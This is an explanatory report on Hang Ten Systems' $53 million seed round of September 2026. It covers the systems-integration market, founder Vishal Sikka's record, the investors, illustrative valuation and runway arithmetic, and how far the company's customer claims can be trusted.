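# Hang Ten Systems and its $53 million seed round of September 2026

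## The company, its founder and the business it enters

Hang Ten Systems, based in Palo Alto, California, builds and runs business software for large organisations and uses AI agents to write much of the code. Lianhe Zaobao's *淡马锡旗下Xora领投 美国AI公司Hang Ten Systems获5300万美元融资* reports that the company announced $53 million of new funding on September 21, 2026, in a round led by the venture firm Xora Innovation, bringing its total funding to $85 million. Xora invests in young AI and "deep tech" companies and is backed by Temasek, Singapore's state investment company.

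This round and an earlier one of $32 million in June were both seed rounds, which are early sales of shares in a young company, normally before a Series A round. The founder and chief executive is Vishal Sikka, who ran the Indian firm Infosys from 2014 to 2017. Infosys makes its money by building, installing and maintaining software for other companies, and it employs a very large workforce to do so. Hang Ten aims to do similar work with far fewer people.

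### Why buying the software is only the start

Large organisations use enterprise software to handle their accounts, staff, purchasing and production. Much of it is standard software that vendors such as Germany's SAP sell to thousands of buyers, who each adapt it. *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (Chaddha, 2026) describes this work as "endless cycles of configuration, customization, integration, and testing". Navin Chaddha is managing partner of Mayfield, the venture firm that led Hang Ten's June round, so he has a reason to make the old way sound tedious. His list of tasks is fair, but it omits data migration and maintenance.

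A hypothetical manufacturer, Halden Pumps, has four factories in three countries and a different old accounting system in each country. It buys SAP's finance software to replace all three.

The first step is configuration. The product can keep almost any company's books, so someone has to specify which accounts Halden has, which legal entity owns which factory, what tax applies to a pump shipped from Poland to Norway, and who may approve an invoice above €50,000. Someone who knows the product's settings does this with someone who knows Halden, without any programming. They often discover that the three countries do the same thing in different ways and that nobody has decided which is right.

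Customisation means writing extra code for what the standard product's settings can't handle. Halden, for example, pays its distributors a rebate that depends on twelve months of sales and on which pumps they sold. If no setting covers that, a programmer writes the rule in code that belongs to Halden alone and that Halden will have to maintain.

The work also includes integration, because the finance system has to exchange data with two banks, a payroll provider, the warehouses and a production-scheduling program written in 1998 by an employee who has since retired. Companies do still use programs that old. Northeast Herald's *90 million jobs at risk?* quotes Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, complaining that for 60 or 70 years companies did not replace their legacy systems but "kept adding to them".

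Migration means moving the old records across. The three old systems list the same steel supplier under five names, with different payment terms, and only someone in purchasing can tell which terms are current. The factories keep shipping pumps throughout. The venture firm Greylock writes in *Introducing Axiamatic*, a post about a start-up that sells tools for managing such projects, that companies never start from scratch and are always migrating live systems and reconciling years of old data.

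To test the new system, the team follows an order from quotation to payment, then closes a month's books in both the old and new systems and compares the totals. A €200 difference might come from a harmless rounding rule or a wrong tax code on every export invoice, and finding the cause takes the same work either way. Maintenance after the switch includes updating tax rates, retesting the rebate code when SAP ships an update, and adding a fifth factory when Halden buys a competitor.

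Little of this work is writing code. Much of it is finding out what the company actually does and getting someone to decide what it should do. Projects often run late or over budget for that reason as much as for technical ones. Rajiv Gupta, whose company Axiamatic sells the project-management tools mentioned above, told Fortune (2026) that these programmes "have exceeded the human capacity for cognition and coordination". Gupta has a commercial interest in saying so, but the complaint will be familiar to anyone who has been through a large software rollout.

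Hang Ten proposes to change the first step. In its launch announcement, which appears in SVDaily's *Hang Ten Reels In $32 Million* (2026), the company argued that AI has made code so cheap that adapting a standard product no longer makes sense, and that it can build, change and run software continuously "at a fraction of the cost and time". Halden would get a program with the rebate rule in it from the start. Some of the configuration would disappear, since there would be no general-purpose product to configure. The five names for one supplier and the 1998 scheduling program would remain. Testing might even increase, because thousands of other customers have already found many of the faults in SAP's product, while only Halden would be running its new program.

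### The firms that do the work

Halden makes pumps and will go through this perhaps once in fifteen years, so it has no reason to keep staff who know how to do it. Instead it hires a systems integrator, a firm that installs, adapts, connects and maintains enterprise software for a fee. ISG (2026), which tracks outsourcing contracts, lists Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, Infosys, TCS and Wipro among the providers with more than $10 billion in revenue. The research firm Gartner estimates the whole IT services market at about $1.87 trillion in 2026, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). That figure covers much more than finance systems, and Hang Ten is pursuing only part of the market.

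Integrators have traditionally charged for time and materials, which in practice means hours. For a firm that works this way, revenue is roughly

billable staff × working hours per person × share of those hours billed × hourly rate.

Suppose Halden, an invented customer, has a project that takes 30 people 18 months. If each person bills 160 hours a month at $100 an hour, the project costs $8.64 million. If a second manufacturer wants the same thing at the same time, the integrator needs another 30 people. Customers compare quotes, which limits how much it can raise its rates, and each employee can bill only so many hours a month, so it has to hire to grow. Infosys, TCS and Wipro grew on this model through software development, integration, customised installation and outsourced maintenance, according to ifeng's *2.2亿！成立不到一个月，这家企业级AI创企斩获新融资* (2026).

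Under the same formula, a tool that saves labour can reduce an integrator's revenue, so an integrator might be slower to adopt one than a new firm with no existing revenue to protect. If AI tripled productivity, so that ten people could do Halden's project in the same 18 months, the bill at the old hourly rate would fall by two thirds, to $2.88 million. The integrator could make up the lost revenue with more customers, or charge a fixed price and keep some of the saving, but either is a large change for a company with hundreds of thousands of employees and a sales force that prices by the hour.

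Hang Ten's investors base their case on leverage, meaning the output or revenue a services firm gets per employee. According to a June report in Channel Dive, Mayfield claims that Hang Ten's leverage "grows with every project" and that the company can therefore grow faster than its headcount. Hang Ten had only just come out of stealth at the time and had no track record to support the claim, which described how the investors expected the business to work.

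### Sikka at SAP and Infosys

Sikka worked first for a company that makes standard software and then for one that adapts it. He holds a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, according to NewsX's *Who Is Vishal Sikka?*, and spent about twelve years at SAP, where he became chief technology officer and a member of the executive board.

His best-known work there is HANA, a database that Channel Dive and Chaddha credit him with designing. Older databases keep most of their data on disk and fetch it when a program needs it. HANA holds the data in main memory, which is much faster, so an accounts department can immediately add up millions of ledger entries where it might once have waited for an overnight summary. SAP's current finance software runs on HANA, and moving customers off the older versions has become a large source of work for integrators. Hang Ten also offers these migrations.

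Infosys hired Sikka as chief executive in 2014, the first from outside the founding group. In *The eloquence of ‘no comment’*, a Forbes India column from February 2026, Sinha remembers him arriving "like the breath of fresh air the company needed" and talking about AI, automation and cloud computing well before they became the industry's main subject. Sikka told Sinha in 2016 that N. R. Narayana Murthy, the most prominent of the founders, had summed up the plan in a conversation with him as turning Infosys from a firm that solves the problems customers bring to it into one that goes looking for problems. Sikka thought this was beautifully put.

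Even before that interview, there were reports that Murthy disliked the company's direction. Sikka left in August 2017 after a public quarrel with the founders, in which, according to Fortune India, Murthy accused him of flouting corporate governance norms, among other things. So the open dispute was at least partly about how Sikka ran the company, and not only about AI. However, Pandey reports in *Vishal Sikka Clarifies 2015 OpenAI Donation, Recalls Infosys AI Push* that the AI programme also met resistance inside Infosys.

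Sikka's reputation in India has since recovered. In early 2026 Anthropic released tools that can automate several of the tasks outsourcing firms sell, and those firms' shares fell sharply. Sinha describes widespread praise for Sikka on social media and thinks he deserved it ten years earlier. That view is reasonable, but being early about AI is weak evidence that Sikka can build a services company around it. His three years at Infosys ended before anyone could find out whether his plan would work, and the tools he now relies on did not exist then.

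### Vianai

Sikka's next company is a more useful but murkier precedent. He launched Vianai Systems in 2019 with $50 million, which Knowledge at Wharton's *How a New Startup Aims to Use AI to ‘Amplify Humanity’* also described as seed funding. The investors stayed anonymous, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Vishal Sikka Raises $50 Million For His AI Startup Vianai*. Inc42's *Vishal Sikka’s AI Startup Vian Systems Raises $50 Mn* reports from the regulatory filing that the company had revenue of at most $1 million at that point and that the deal included a contribution of intellectual property. The $50 million may therefore not all have been cash. Vianai raised another $140 million in 2021, bringing its total to $190 million, more than twice what Hang Ten has raised so far.

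Vianai set out to sell a software platform that companies could use to apply AI techniques to their own business and see how those techniques reached their results. Sikka spoke of adding "systems of intelligence" to the record-keeping systems that companies already had. Hang Ten instead puts its own engineers on the customer's problem and sells their labour together with the finished system.

It is unclear what happened to Vianai. Pandey still described Sikka as its founder and chief executive on February 19, 2026, but four months later Channel Dive called it the AI-based analytics firm he had "most recently" run. Chaddha's account of Sikka's career goes from SAP to Infosys to Hang Ten, skipping Vianai, a curious omission for an investor who has known him for 25 years and is recommending him as a founder. Vianai may have closed, been sold or continued under someone else. It may also have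 passed people, code or customers to Hang Ten, which matters because a company that inherits several years of software and contacts is a less surprising success, and probably a less risky investment, than one that starts from nothing.

In 2025, Sikka also co-wrote a paper relevant to his new company, on limits to what language models can reliably do or check.

### The start of Hang Ten

Accounts differ on whether the company began in May or June 2026. ifeng gives the date as "around June", but it also reports Chaddha as saying that Hang Ten had paying customers one month after its founding. Since the public launch was on June 24, that points to a founding in late May at the latest. May therefore seems the better guess, though Chaddha himself writes only that Mayfield partnered with Sikka "at inception".

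Either date leaves very little time before the launch, when Hang Ten was already naming the healthcare group Fresenius and the wind-turbine maker Siemens Gamesa as customers. Companies of that size rarely take on a new supplier in a few weeks, so the relationships probably predate the company. It is unclear whether they came through Vianai or from Sikka's years at SAP and Infosys.

"Hang ten" is a surfing term for walking to the front of the board and curling all ten toes over the edge. In his launch post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Vishal Sikka Returns*, Sikka used the term to compare AI to a wave that people had better learn to ride. He made a bolder claim in the same post, quoted by Deccan Herald, that he had watched people, himself included, "reach in minutes what could take teams years of toil".

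He proposes to use agentic code generation, reusable skills and forward-deployed engineers. In agentic code generation, an AI model plans a piece of software, edits the files, runs programs and tests, and corrects its own work over many steps, whereas older coding assistants suggest the next few lines. A reusable skill is a stored package of instructions, code and domain knowledge that the AI agent loads for a type of task, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. Forward-deployed engineers are the supplier's own engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation and build software for its particular needs. They are the part of the business model most like an ordinary integrator, and the most expensive part to expand.

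Hang Ten's leaders mostly know each other already. Navin Budhiraja, the chief technology officer, previously held the same post at SuccessFactors, a maker of human-resources software that SAP bought. Chaddha also names Sanjay Rajagopalan and Tao Liu, without giving their titles, and says all three have built enterprise systems at global scale. NDTV Profit adds Frank Yu, Pradeep K.P. and Yusuf Safdari, and reports that Sikka has worked with the group for years. Channel Dive calls the leadership "SAP expats", and the early offers fit that description. Mayfield advertises the start-up as an "agentic SAP managed service", which means running a customer's SAP system with the help of AI agents. Hang Ten can sell this service while arguing that AI will displace off-the-shelf software such as SAP's, because large companies will keep their SAP systems for years and looking after one is a good way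 to learn what might replace it. For now, though, the service puts Hang Ten in much the same market as the integrators.

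## The two seed rounds and their price

Hang Ten announced its first round, of $32 million, on Wednesday, June 24, 2026. Mayfield led the round, and Aramco Ventures and a group of individuals joined it. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and invests the most, but Hang Ten's press release, reprinted on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country, doesn't break the sum down by investor. Xora led the second round, of $53 million. Lianhe Zaobao dates that announcement to Monday, September 21, though the paper's wording would also fit a release a few days earlier.

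The two rounds closed five weeks apart but were announced about twelve weeks apart, so the five-week gap given in some reports can look like a mistake. A round closes when the investors have signed the purchase documents and sent the money, and the company can announce it any time after that. Start-ups often wait, for instance until they can name a new customer in the same announcement.

If the first round had closed by June 24, when the company wrote that it "has raised" the money, then the second closed by about July 29. Hang Ten was probably two months old at the time. Sikka has said that investors paid a higher price in the second round, when they could have had about five weeks' more evidence than Mayfield did. That is long enough to sign a contract or watch a good demonstration, but too short to replace a large company's finance system and close a quarter's books on it. The higher price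 is therefore better evidence of how much investors wanted to invest than of how well the software works.

### What "seed" means at this size

In practice, a funding round is a seed round if the company and its investors call it one, since no regulator defines the term. Investors in an American start-up usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before the founders get anything if the company is sold. The company creates a new class of these shares for each stage and names it in its charter, starting with Series Seed, then Series A, Series B and so on. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026 Report* (2026) uses those names to label rounds. The law firm Fenwick & West produces the report with Carta, a company that keeps share registers for start-ups.

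Fenwick counts the first sale of shares in a series as the "primary" round and any later sale in that series as a "bridge" round. If Hang Ten sold seed shares both times, this method would classify its $53 million round as a bridge. That would be an odd label, because a bridge round is usually a modest top-up for a company that needs a few more months before it can raise properly. Hang Ten's $53 million round was much larger than the one before it, and nobody has suggested that the company was short of cash.

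The term "seed round" used to be more informative. Crunchbase News (2026) describes the stereotypical seed round as a small, risky bet on an unproven founder, classically in the low single-digit millions. The Series A came later, once some customers were using the product, and paid for selling it to more of them. Hang Ten is new and has no track record, like a traditional seed company, but Sikka is hardly an unproven founder, and the company named large customers on the day it launched.

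Companies label similar sums differently. Axiamatic, the project-management start-up, came out of stealth with $54 million, which Greylock describes as a seed round and a Series A with different lead investors. Hang Ten raised almost as much in its second round alone and called all of it seed, as Vianai did with its first $50 million. One possible reason is that a company can save the Series A name for a round when it has revenue to show, and fewer people will ask to see its revenue before then.

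The "seed" label still gives some indication of Hang Ten's age and of how little investors could inspect when they paid, but almost none of how much they invested.

### How unusual the amounts are

In 2025, 75% of American seed deals were for $5 million or less, down from 93% in 2018, according to Pipeline Road's (2026) summary of figures from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. About 360 deals, or 9%, were for $10 million or more, which implies roughly 4,000 seed deals in all, excluding those under $200,000. Just over 300 were between $10 million and $50 million, the range Hang Ten's first round would fall in. Only a little more than 20 reached $50 million, so the second round would be in about the largest 0.5%.

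Seed money has shifted to larger rounds much faster than the number of deals has. The share of seed funding that went to rounds of up to $5 million fell from 70% in 2018 to 26% in 2025. A few very large deals account for part of the drop, including $2 billion for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which was about a tenth of the $19.4 billion in seed funding that year.

Figures for 2026 are patchier. Peony, a company that sells software for sharing deal documents, gives a median of $3 million for American seed rounds in the first quarter in its blog post *Q1 2026 Startup Fundraising Benchmarks* (2026). Peony attributes the number to the bank J.P. Morgan and says that PitchBook, another funding database, confirms it. The number is plausible, because the Crunchbase totals for 2025 average just under $5 million a deal, and a few giant rounds can pull an average well above the median. But it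 is second-hand, and the post's arithmetic elsewhere is shaky. Peony describes a typical Series A as $20 million invested in a company worth $49 million before the investment, and calls that roughly 23% of the company, when 20 divided by 69 is 29%. For anything important, J.P. Morgan or PitchBook would be better sources for the median.

If the figure for a typical seed round is about right, Hang Ten's first round was more than ten times the typical size and its second nearly eighteen times. The second round was also more than two and a half times Peony's figure of $20 million for a typical Series A, which deserves the same caution.

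These comparisons cover every kind of start-up. Fenwick found that AI companies beat the wider market on both round size and valuation at the seed stage, and that they received 61% of all venture money in the first quarter of 2026. Hang Ten's two rounds total less than $100 million, which is fairly small compared with the largest early-stage rounds. Fortune (2026), citing Crunchbase, reported at the end of January that more than 40% of the year's seed and Series A money so far had gone into rounds of $100 million or more. That figure covers only one month, which included a $480 million seed round for the AI lab Humans&.

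Labs of that kind often need the money for computing, whereas Hang Ten presents itself as a services company. Its founder may be a better explanation for the rounds. Crunchbase News observes that a growing share of early funding seems to go to people with a long record, including those who have started companies before, and Sikka is an obvious example. Investors have also become choosier. In *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* (Dowd, 2026), Lindsey Mignano, a lawyer who advises early-stage investors, says that a firm that once wrote three cheques of $3 million now writes one of $9 million.

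### The undisclosed valuation

Hang Ten has not disclosed its valuation. The only public clue is Sikka's remark that the second round was at a higher price than the first, and he gave no price for either.

The missing number is the share of the company that the investors bought. The post-money valuation, meaning the value of the whole company with the new money included, follows from it:

post-money valuation = amount raised ÷ share of the company sold.

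Subtracting the new money from the post-money valuation gives the pre-money valuation, or what the investors thought the company was worth before they paid in. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates, and leave out complications such as shares set aside for future employees.

| Share sold in the round | June round ($32m): post-money | September round ($53m): post-money | September round: pre-money |
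|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $320m | $530m | $477m |
| 15% | $213m | $353m | $300m |
| 20% | $160m | $265m | $212m |
| 25% | $128m | $212m | $159m |

Sikka's remark rules out some combinations of stakes. Suppose Mayfield's group bought 10%, valuing the company at $320 million including their investment. If Xora's group then bought 20%, they would have valued the company at $212 million before their own investment, a third less, which contradicts Sikka. But his remark is consistent with 20% in both rounds, in which case the price rises by about a third in five weeks. It is also consistent with 20% followed by 10%, in which case the price roughly triples. Both fit "priced higher", but they would imply very different investor views of the company.

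Typical deals narrow the range slightly. Dowd, who writes for Carta, puts the median share sold at both the seed stage and Series A between 19% and 20%, close to the historical norm, which would value Hang Ten at around $270 million in the second round. The real number may well be higher, because two sales of 20% would leave everyone who held shares before June with 64% of the company, and a founder can usually refuse to sell that much when investors are competing to invest. According to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), deal terms currently favour founders. But Carta also found that early-stage valuations softened in the first quarter, and a services company may not command the same price as a software company. A valuation above $265 million seems a little more likely than one below it, but that is a guess.

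Any of these figures would be far above normal. The median seed-stage company on Carta was worth $24 million post-money in the last quarter of 2025, a record, and Hang Ten's second round alone raised $53 million, more than twice that. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* reports a talk in which Peter Walker, Carta's head of insights, said that only the top 5% of seed rounds exceed a valuation of $80 million. If Hang Ten had been worth $80 million after its second round, the new investors would own 66% of it. Founders hardly ever agree to that, so the company is almost certainly well inside the top 5%.

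A high valuation for Hang Ten could reflect the size of the round rather than an estimate of what the business will be worth. Andy Triedman of the venture firm Theory Ventures told Dowd that the share sold in early rounds hardly changes, so valuations have to rise when investors want to put in more money. If a firm wants to invest $53 million and the founder won't sell more than 15%, the valuation has to be at least $353 million, whatever the revenue forecast. Triedman, who invests at these prices himself, called many of them "irrational or hard to justify".

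If Hang Ten is incorporated in Delaware, as most venture-backed American companies are, anyone can order a copy of its charter. A charter normally gives the original price of each class of preferred shares and the number of shares the company may issue. Those figures would allow a much better estimate than the table does.

### What the money is for

Most of the uses Hang Ten has stated for the money involve staff. In June the company wrote that it would build its team and expand its work with global enterprises, and NDTV Profit specified the engineering team. In September it listed more project delivery capacity, larger engineering and consulting teams, and continued development of its AI platforms, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The June uses did not include consulting or the platforms. Hang Ten has not published how it will divide the money. The split matters because a platform can serve another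 customer at little extra cost, while a consultant can serve only a limited number of customers at a time.

Spending its funding on staff is consistent with Hang Ten's promise to grow faster than its headcount, because a firm this small has to hire whatever its methods are. It had only about 20 to 25 people in September. At 25, it had raised $3.4 million per person.

How long $85 million lasts depends almost entirely on how many people join. Assume that each employee costs $400,000 a year, including salary, benefits, travel, office space and the bill for AI models, and that no customer pays anything. Then

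years of funding = $85 million ÷ (number of employees × $400,000).

A staff of 25 costs $10 million a year, so the money lasts eight and a half years. A staff of 100 would spend it in a little over two years, and a staff of 250, at $100 million a year, in about ten months.

The figure of 250 comes from a June report that Hang Ten planned to hire that many people, and it needs a better source. In a release that month, the company said it was hiring "across delivery, engineering, sales, and leadership" but gave no number. Channel Dive and SVDaily gave none either when they covered the launch. A plan for 250 hires is not absurd for a services firm with large customers, but it would mean growing about tenfold, and the report may have presented a long-term ambition as a hiring plan.

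More realistically, Hang Ten would hire gradually. If it grew steadily from 25 people to 250 over two years, still without revenue, it would run out of money after about 21 months, with roughly 220 employees. How long the money lasts also depends on the cost per employee. Experienced AI engineers in Palo Alto can cost well over $400,000 a year, whereas a team largely in India would cost far less. At an average of $150,000, the same money would support 250 people for two years and three months.

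Hang Ten does have paying customers, and Lianhe Zaobao reports that it has recently signed several contracts worth millions of dollars each. With 250 people, income of $50 million a year would make the $85 million last twenty months instead of ten. With 25 people, $10 million a year would cover all the costs in the example.

A company of 25 therefore has no obvious need for a second round five weeks after its first. The most natural explanation is that it intends to become much larger soon. It may also have taken the money because investors offered it. Sandeep Menon, who runs the marketing-software start-up Auxia, told Dowd that his company had planned to raise less than the $23.5 million it took, but accepted extra because demand was strong. Any young supplier of large companies also has a practical reason to raise more money. Purchasing departments check whether a supplier will still exist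 in three years before they give it access to the accounts, and they often take two or three months to pay an invoice. A supplier that has agreed a fixed price for a project may have to pay its engineers for much longer than that before the customer owes it anything.

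## Investors, customers and the contracts so far

Hang Ten is a slightly odd investment for Xora, which mostly backs companies with harder technology. The firm invests in AI infrastructure, applied AI and "deep tech", meaning companies built on difficult science or engineering. Temasek, its anchor limited partner, supplies a large part of the money, and Xora's partners choose the investments. The companies Xora lists include Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machines, and Celestial AI, a developer of optical links between chips that the chipmaker Marvell has since bought. Xora also led a round for Vinci, whose AI runs thousands of physics simulations of a hardware design in hours. Investors can have engineers examine that kind of technology, but at a four-month-old services company they can examine little besides the people.

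Phil Inagaki, Xora's managing partner and chief investment officer, told Lianhe Zaobao that technology has long been one of the main costs in important industries. He said companies struggle to turn AI into economically valuable projects safely and quickly, so they need a different type of partner. His reasoning, roughly, is that implementation holds back adoption. That is plausible, since even finding out which of five supplier records is correct can be hard. But his reason supports AI services in general more than Hang Ten in particular, and Accenture could make the same argument.

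Inagaki added that companies in Singapore and the wider region feel the same urgency. Xora promises the companies it backs access to Temasek's network, and Temasek owns large stakes in Singapore's biggest bank, national airline and main telecoms operator. Hang Ten may well look for its next customers there.

### The other backers

Mayfield says it invested because of Sikka himself. The firm makes 70% of its investments at inception, when there is usually little else to go on, and Chaddha writes that it invests "in people first". According to Business Today's *It is time to ride this wave* (2026), Sikka's launch post calls Chaddha a longtime friend from Stanford. A friend of 25 years knows things about a founder that due diligence would not turn up, including how he behaves when a job goes badly, but will probably judge him less harshly than some other investors would.

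Chaddha also argues, in the June press release on KBEW 98 Country, that Sikka "has done this before" at SAP and Infosys. This overstates the similarity, because both companies were already very large when Sikka joined, and building a services company from nothing is a different job.

Sourcery's *17x Midas List VC Navin Chaddha on The 100x AI Opportunity* summarises Chaddha's stricter standard for young AI companies as real customers, high margins and repeatability. It contrasts these with "vibe revenue", which presumably means sales that come from excitement about AI and may not last. Hang Ten seems to have real customers, but its margins are not public, and it can only show repeatability by selling similar work to several customers and doing it more cheaply each time.

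Xora's decision to invest after Mayfield is some reassurance, since a second firm looked at the company and paid a higher price. But Mayfield's *Navin Chaddha* page lists Upscale AI among Chaddha's investments, and Xora also has a stake in it. Shared investments are common among venture firms and don't suggest anything improper, but they make Xora's judgement a little less independent.

Aramco Ventures is the venture arm of Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, and has $7.5 billion in committed capital. The June release calls its investment "strategic", a term for investors who want something for their own business as well as a financial return. Mahdi Aladel, the chief executive of Aramco Ventures, cited the team's AI experience, its record of delivering large systems and its "deep enterprise relationships worldwide" as reasons for investing. Such relationships are a good reason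 to expect the first few contracts but a weaker reason to expect dozens more, because Sikka knows a limited number of chief executives and can't pass those relationships on to new employees.

Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, and Sanjay Mehrotra, who runs the memory-chip maker Micron, are also investors. They invested as individuals, so their investments don't show that Intel or Micron is a customer. Tan was a venture capitalist for decades before he ran Intel, so his investment is less remarkable than his job title suggests. Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo, has a more active role as a board member. Directors can normally replace the chief executive and see the accounts, so Yang should know much more than the public does about how the contracts are going.

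Inagaki, Chaddha and Aladel did not cite a finished Hang Ten system among their reasons, and the company could hardly have had one in June.

### What counts as a customer

Start-ups use the word "customer" loosely, which matters more for a services company than for one selling subscriptions. A services contract may take months to sign and years to complete, whereas a subscriber can start using and paying for a standard product the same day.

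A prospect is an organisation that might buy. "Late-stage" usually means that it has seen a proposal and is discussing price or terms, but each sales team sets its own definition. A supplier can even win a tender and still not have a contract. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, has chosen Cognizant over four other bidders to manage its data centres for seven years, in work worth £132.2 million. Mint's *Cognizant beats TCS, HCLTech* reports that the two will not sign before January 27, 2027, so Network Rail is still a prospect for now.

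A signed contract can commit the two sides to very little. For example, the Saudi firm MIS signed a five-year framework agreement to lease data-centre facilities to Aramco. The agreement fixes terms and prices in advance, but its value will depend on individual purchase orders from Aramco, according to Telecompaper's *MIS wins Aramco contract to lease data centre infrastructure*.

Work is under way once the supplier's people have started a full project or a small paid trial. A project is finished when the customer has accepted the system and relies on it. For Halden Pumps, that might be the first month it closes its books with the old systems switched off.

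Recognised revenue is the part of a contract's price that accounting rules let the supplier count as earned. In a long services project, that part normally grows as the work is done. The contract's headline value can be many times larger. HCLTech, an Indian integrator, has a contract worth an estimated $1.14 billion that runs from July 2026 to December 2031, according to IANS's *HCLTech bags $1.14 billion AI deal from Europe-based Fortune Global 50 firm* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $207 million a year.

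The gap between a contract's total value and the revenue earned from it is widest just after signing. If Halden had signed a three-year, $6 million contract with Hang Ten on August 1, with the work spread evenly, Hang Ten would earn about $167,000 a month. By September 21, it could truthfully have announced a multimillion-dollar contract after earning less than $300,000 from it.

### Sorting Hang Ten's claims

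There has been no news of further customers or contracts since the September announcement, so the claims below are still the latest.

| Claim | Stage it supports | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Gamesa is a customer | Work under way | A system in daily use, with its cost |
| Fresenius, or Fresenius Kabi, is a customer | Work under way | The same, plus a statement of what the project is |
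| Aramco is a customer | A contract, at least | Orders from an operating department, won against competitors |
| 21 enterprises | A mixture of customers and late-stage prospects | The number that have signed |
| Several multimillion-dollar contracts | Signed | Length, and revenue so far |
| One contract within 25 days of a first meeting | Signed | Its size, and the usual time for the others |
| Paying customers a month after the founding | Some work that customers paid for | The amount |

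None of these claims includes a finished project or a revenue figure. That is understandable for a company that was about four months old in September, but it limits what a customer list can show.

Siemens Gamesa is the best-supported customer because its chief executive, Vinod Philip, has spoken publicly about Hang Ten. In June he said that every enterprise he knew wanted trustworthy guidance on AI and help with improving large operational programmes, and that his company was "delighted to work with Hang Ten on several strategic initiatives". This confirms a relationship and suggests more than one project, but Philip didn't say what the initiatives were or whether any had produced a result. His remark that he was "excited to see Vishal and his team tackle this challenge" suggests that the work was at an early stage. He spoke publicly about Hang Ten again in September, which suggests that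 the relationship had lasted the summer.

Some accounts, including Chaddha's and Channel Dive's, name the customer as Siemens Energy. They are almost certainly describing the same relationship, because Siemens Gamesa is Siemens Energy's wind business and Energymagz gives Philip's title as executive vice president for wind at the parent company. The two names should therefore count as one customer, and they are not evidence that Siemens Energy's gas-turbine and power-grid divisions are also buying from Hang Ten.

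Siemens Gamesa also has an unusually strong reason to try a cheap new supplier. It withdrew one of its onshore turbines from sale in 2023 and set up a task force to deal with quality problems in two product lines. GreentechLead's *Siemens Gamesa Wind Business Improves Profitability in Q2 FY 2026* attributes the company's recovery partly to lower costs and higher productivity. Siemens Gamesa's managers may accept risks that managers at a company under less pressure wouldn't, but they will probably notice quite quickly if the savings don't arrive.

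There is less evidence about Fresenius. According to the June release, Hang Ten is working with it on "AI-native project delivery", which could describe almost anything the company does. The customer is also named as Fresenius Kabi, the division that makes infusion medicines and clinical nutrition. If Kabi is the buyer, the contract may involve only that division's systems, much as with Siemens.

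The count of 21 enterprises is the least informative number because it includes late-stage prospects. If Siemens Gamesa, Fresenius and Aramco are all in it and at least two of the others are prospects, the company has between 3 and 19 actual customers. With a staff of 20 to 25, some of whom presumably manage, sell or work on its own tools, it could hardly have been running substantial projects at 19 large companies, so either the number is probably in the lower half of that range or many of the jobs are small.

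"Several multimillion-dollar contracts" is more useful because it refers to signed business. If "several" means at least three and "multimillion" means at least $2 million, the contracts total at least $6 million, enough to cover 15 employees for a year at the $400,000 each assumed earlier. How impressive that is depends on how long the contracts last. Shamrock AI, another enterprise start-up founded in 2026, says its contracts typically start at around $200,000 a year and can exceed $2 million, according to Business Standard's *Shamrock AI raises $5 million in seed round led by Endiya Partners*. A $2 million contract would be near the top of that range if it lasted one year, but ordinary if it lasted three.

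Lianhe Zaobao reports that the contracts cover consulting as well as development. Philip's remark about guidance suggests the same. Advising a board on its AI plans can be lucrative, but it would be little evidence that Hang Ten's agents can build a finance system.

Twenty-five days from first meeting to signed contract is fast. Fortune's *Exclusive AI startup Axiamatic raises 54 million* (2026) reports that Axiamatic's Rajiv Gupta was pleased to have taken some prospects from a first meeting to a paid six-figure contract within a quarter. Network Rail will not sign until more than two months after its compulsory waiting period ends, though public bodies have to follow procurement rules that private companies don't.

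It is also a single contract, and a company will naturally mention its quickest. Large buyers can move fast on a short first assignment that fits within one executive's spending limit, then take much longer to approve the main project. And, as with the first customers, the buyer may already have known Sikka and so done much of the usual checking before the meeting.

RapidCanvas is a somewhat older company that also combines an AI platform with engineers who work on the customer's problem. It reports eightfold growth in annual recurring revenue over six quarters and says that more than 40% of its customers run several AI applications in production, according to Business Standard's *RapidCanvas raises $29 million in Series B round led by Vertex Ventures* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and eightfold growth from an unstated base could still be a small sum. But they reflect systems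 in use and repeat business, and Hang Ten should be able to publish similar figures by late 2027 if its projects go well.

### Aramco on both sides of the table

Aramco invested in Hang Ten through Aramco Ventures in June and is also a customer. The June release named Siemens Gamesa and Fresenius as customers but not Aramco, so the investment probably came before the contract, although the two sides may have been discussing both at once.

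One can see this as informed backing. A venture firm that wants to know whether enterprise software works has to ask other companies' customers. Aramco can have its own accountants and engineers work with Hang Ten's and watch them attempt a real task. A faulty purchasing or payroll system at a company of Aramco's size could also easily cost it more than a stake in a seed round. If Aramco's technical staff had disliked what they saw, the operating company could have bought nothing while the venture arm kept its shares. The contract therefore shows that people with access to the product, and a reason to care whether it worked, were willing to go ahead.

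According to the June release, Aramco Ventures speeds up sales by "connecting its portfolio companies to deployment opportunities within Aramco". Hang Ten was in effect getting both money and an introduction in exchange for its shares. A manufacturer choosing between Hang Ten and Infosys has no venture arm recommending one of them, so Aramco's choice is a poor guide to what the manufacturer would choose.

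An investor that becomes a customer also gets some of its money back on paper, since new revenue can raise the value of its shares. For each dollar it spends, the gain is roughly

share of the company owned × value that investors put on each dollar of annual revenue.

Suppose Aramco owns 3% of Hang Ten and investors value the company at ten times its annual revenue (both numbers are invented). A contract with Aramco worth $3 million a year would then add $30 million to the company's value and $900,000 to Aramco's stake, or 30 cents for every dollar Aramco spent. A 30% discount is no reason to buy useless software, especially for an oil company to which these sums are trivial, so a sham contract seems very unlikely. The discount could still tip a close decision, but the introduction probably matters more.

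Listed suppliers often have to disclose details of their contracts. The Saudi pipe maker East Pipes told the stock exchange when it signed contracts with Aramco in December. Free Press Journal's *Welspun Corp’s Saudi Associate Bags Aramco Contracts* reports that they are worth more than 466 million riyals including tax, run for ten months and should begin to affect the accounts in the first quarter of 2027. Hang Ten is private and has no such obligation. Its Aramco contract could be a large project, a short trial or a framework agreement like the one MIS signed.

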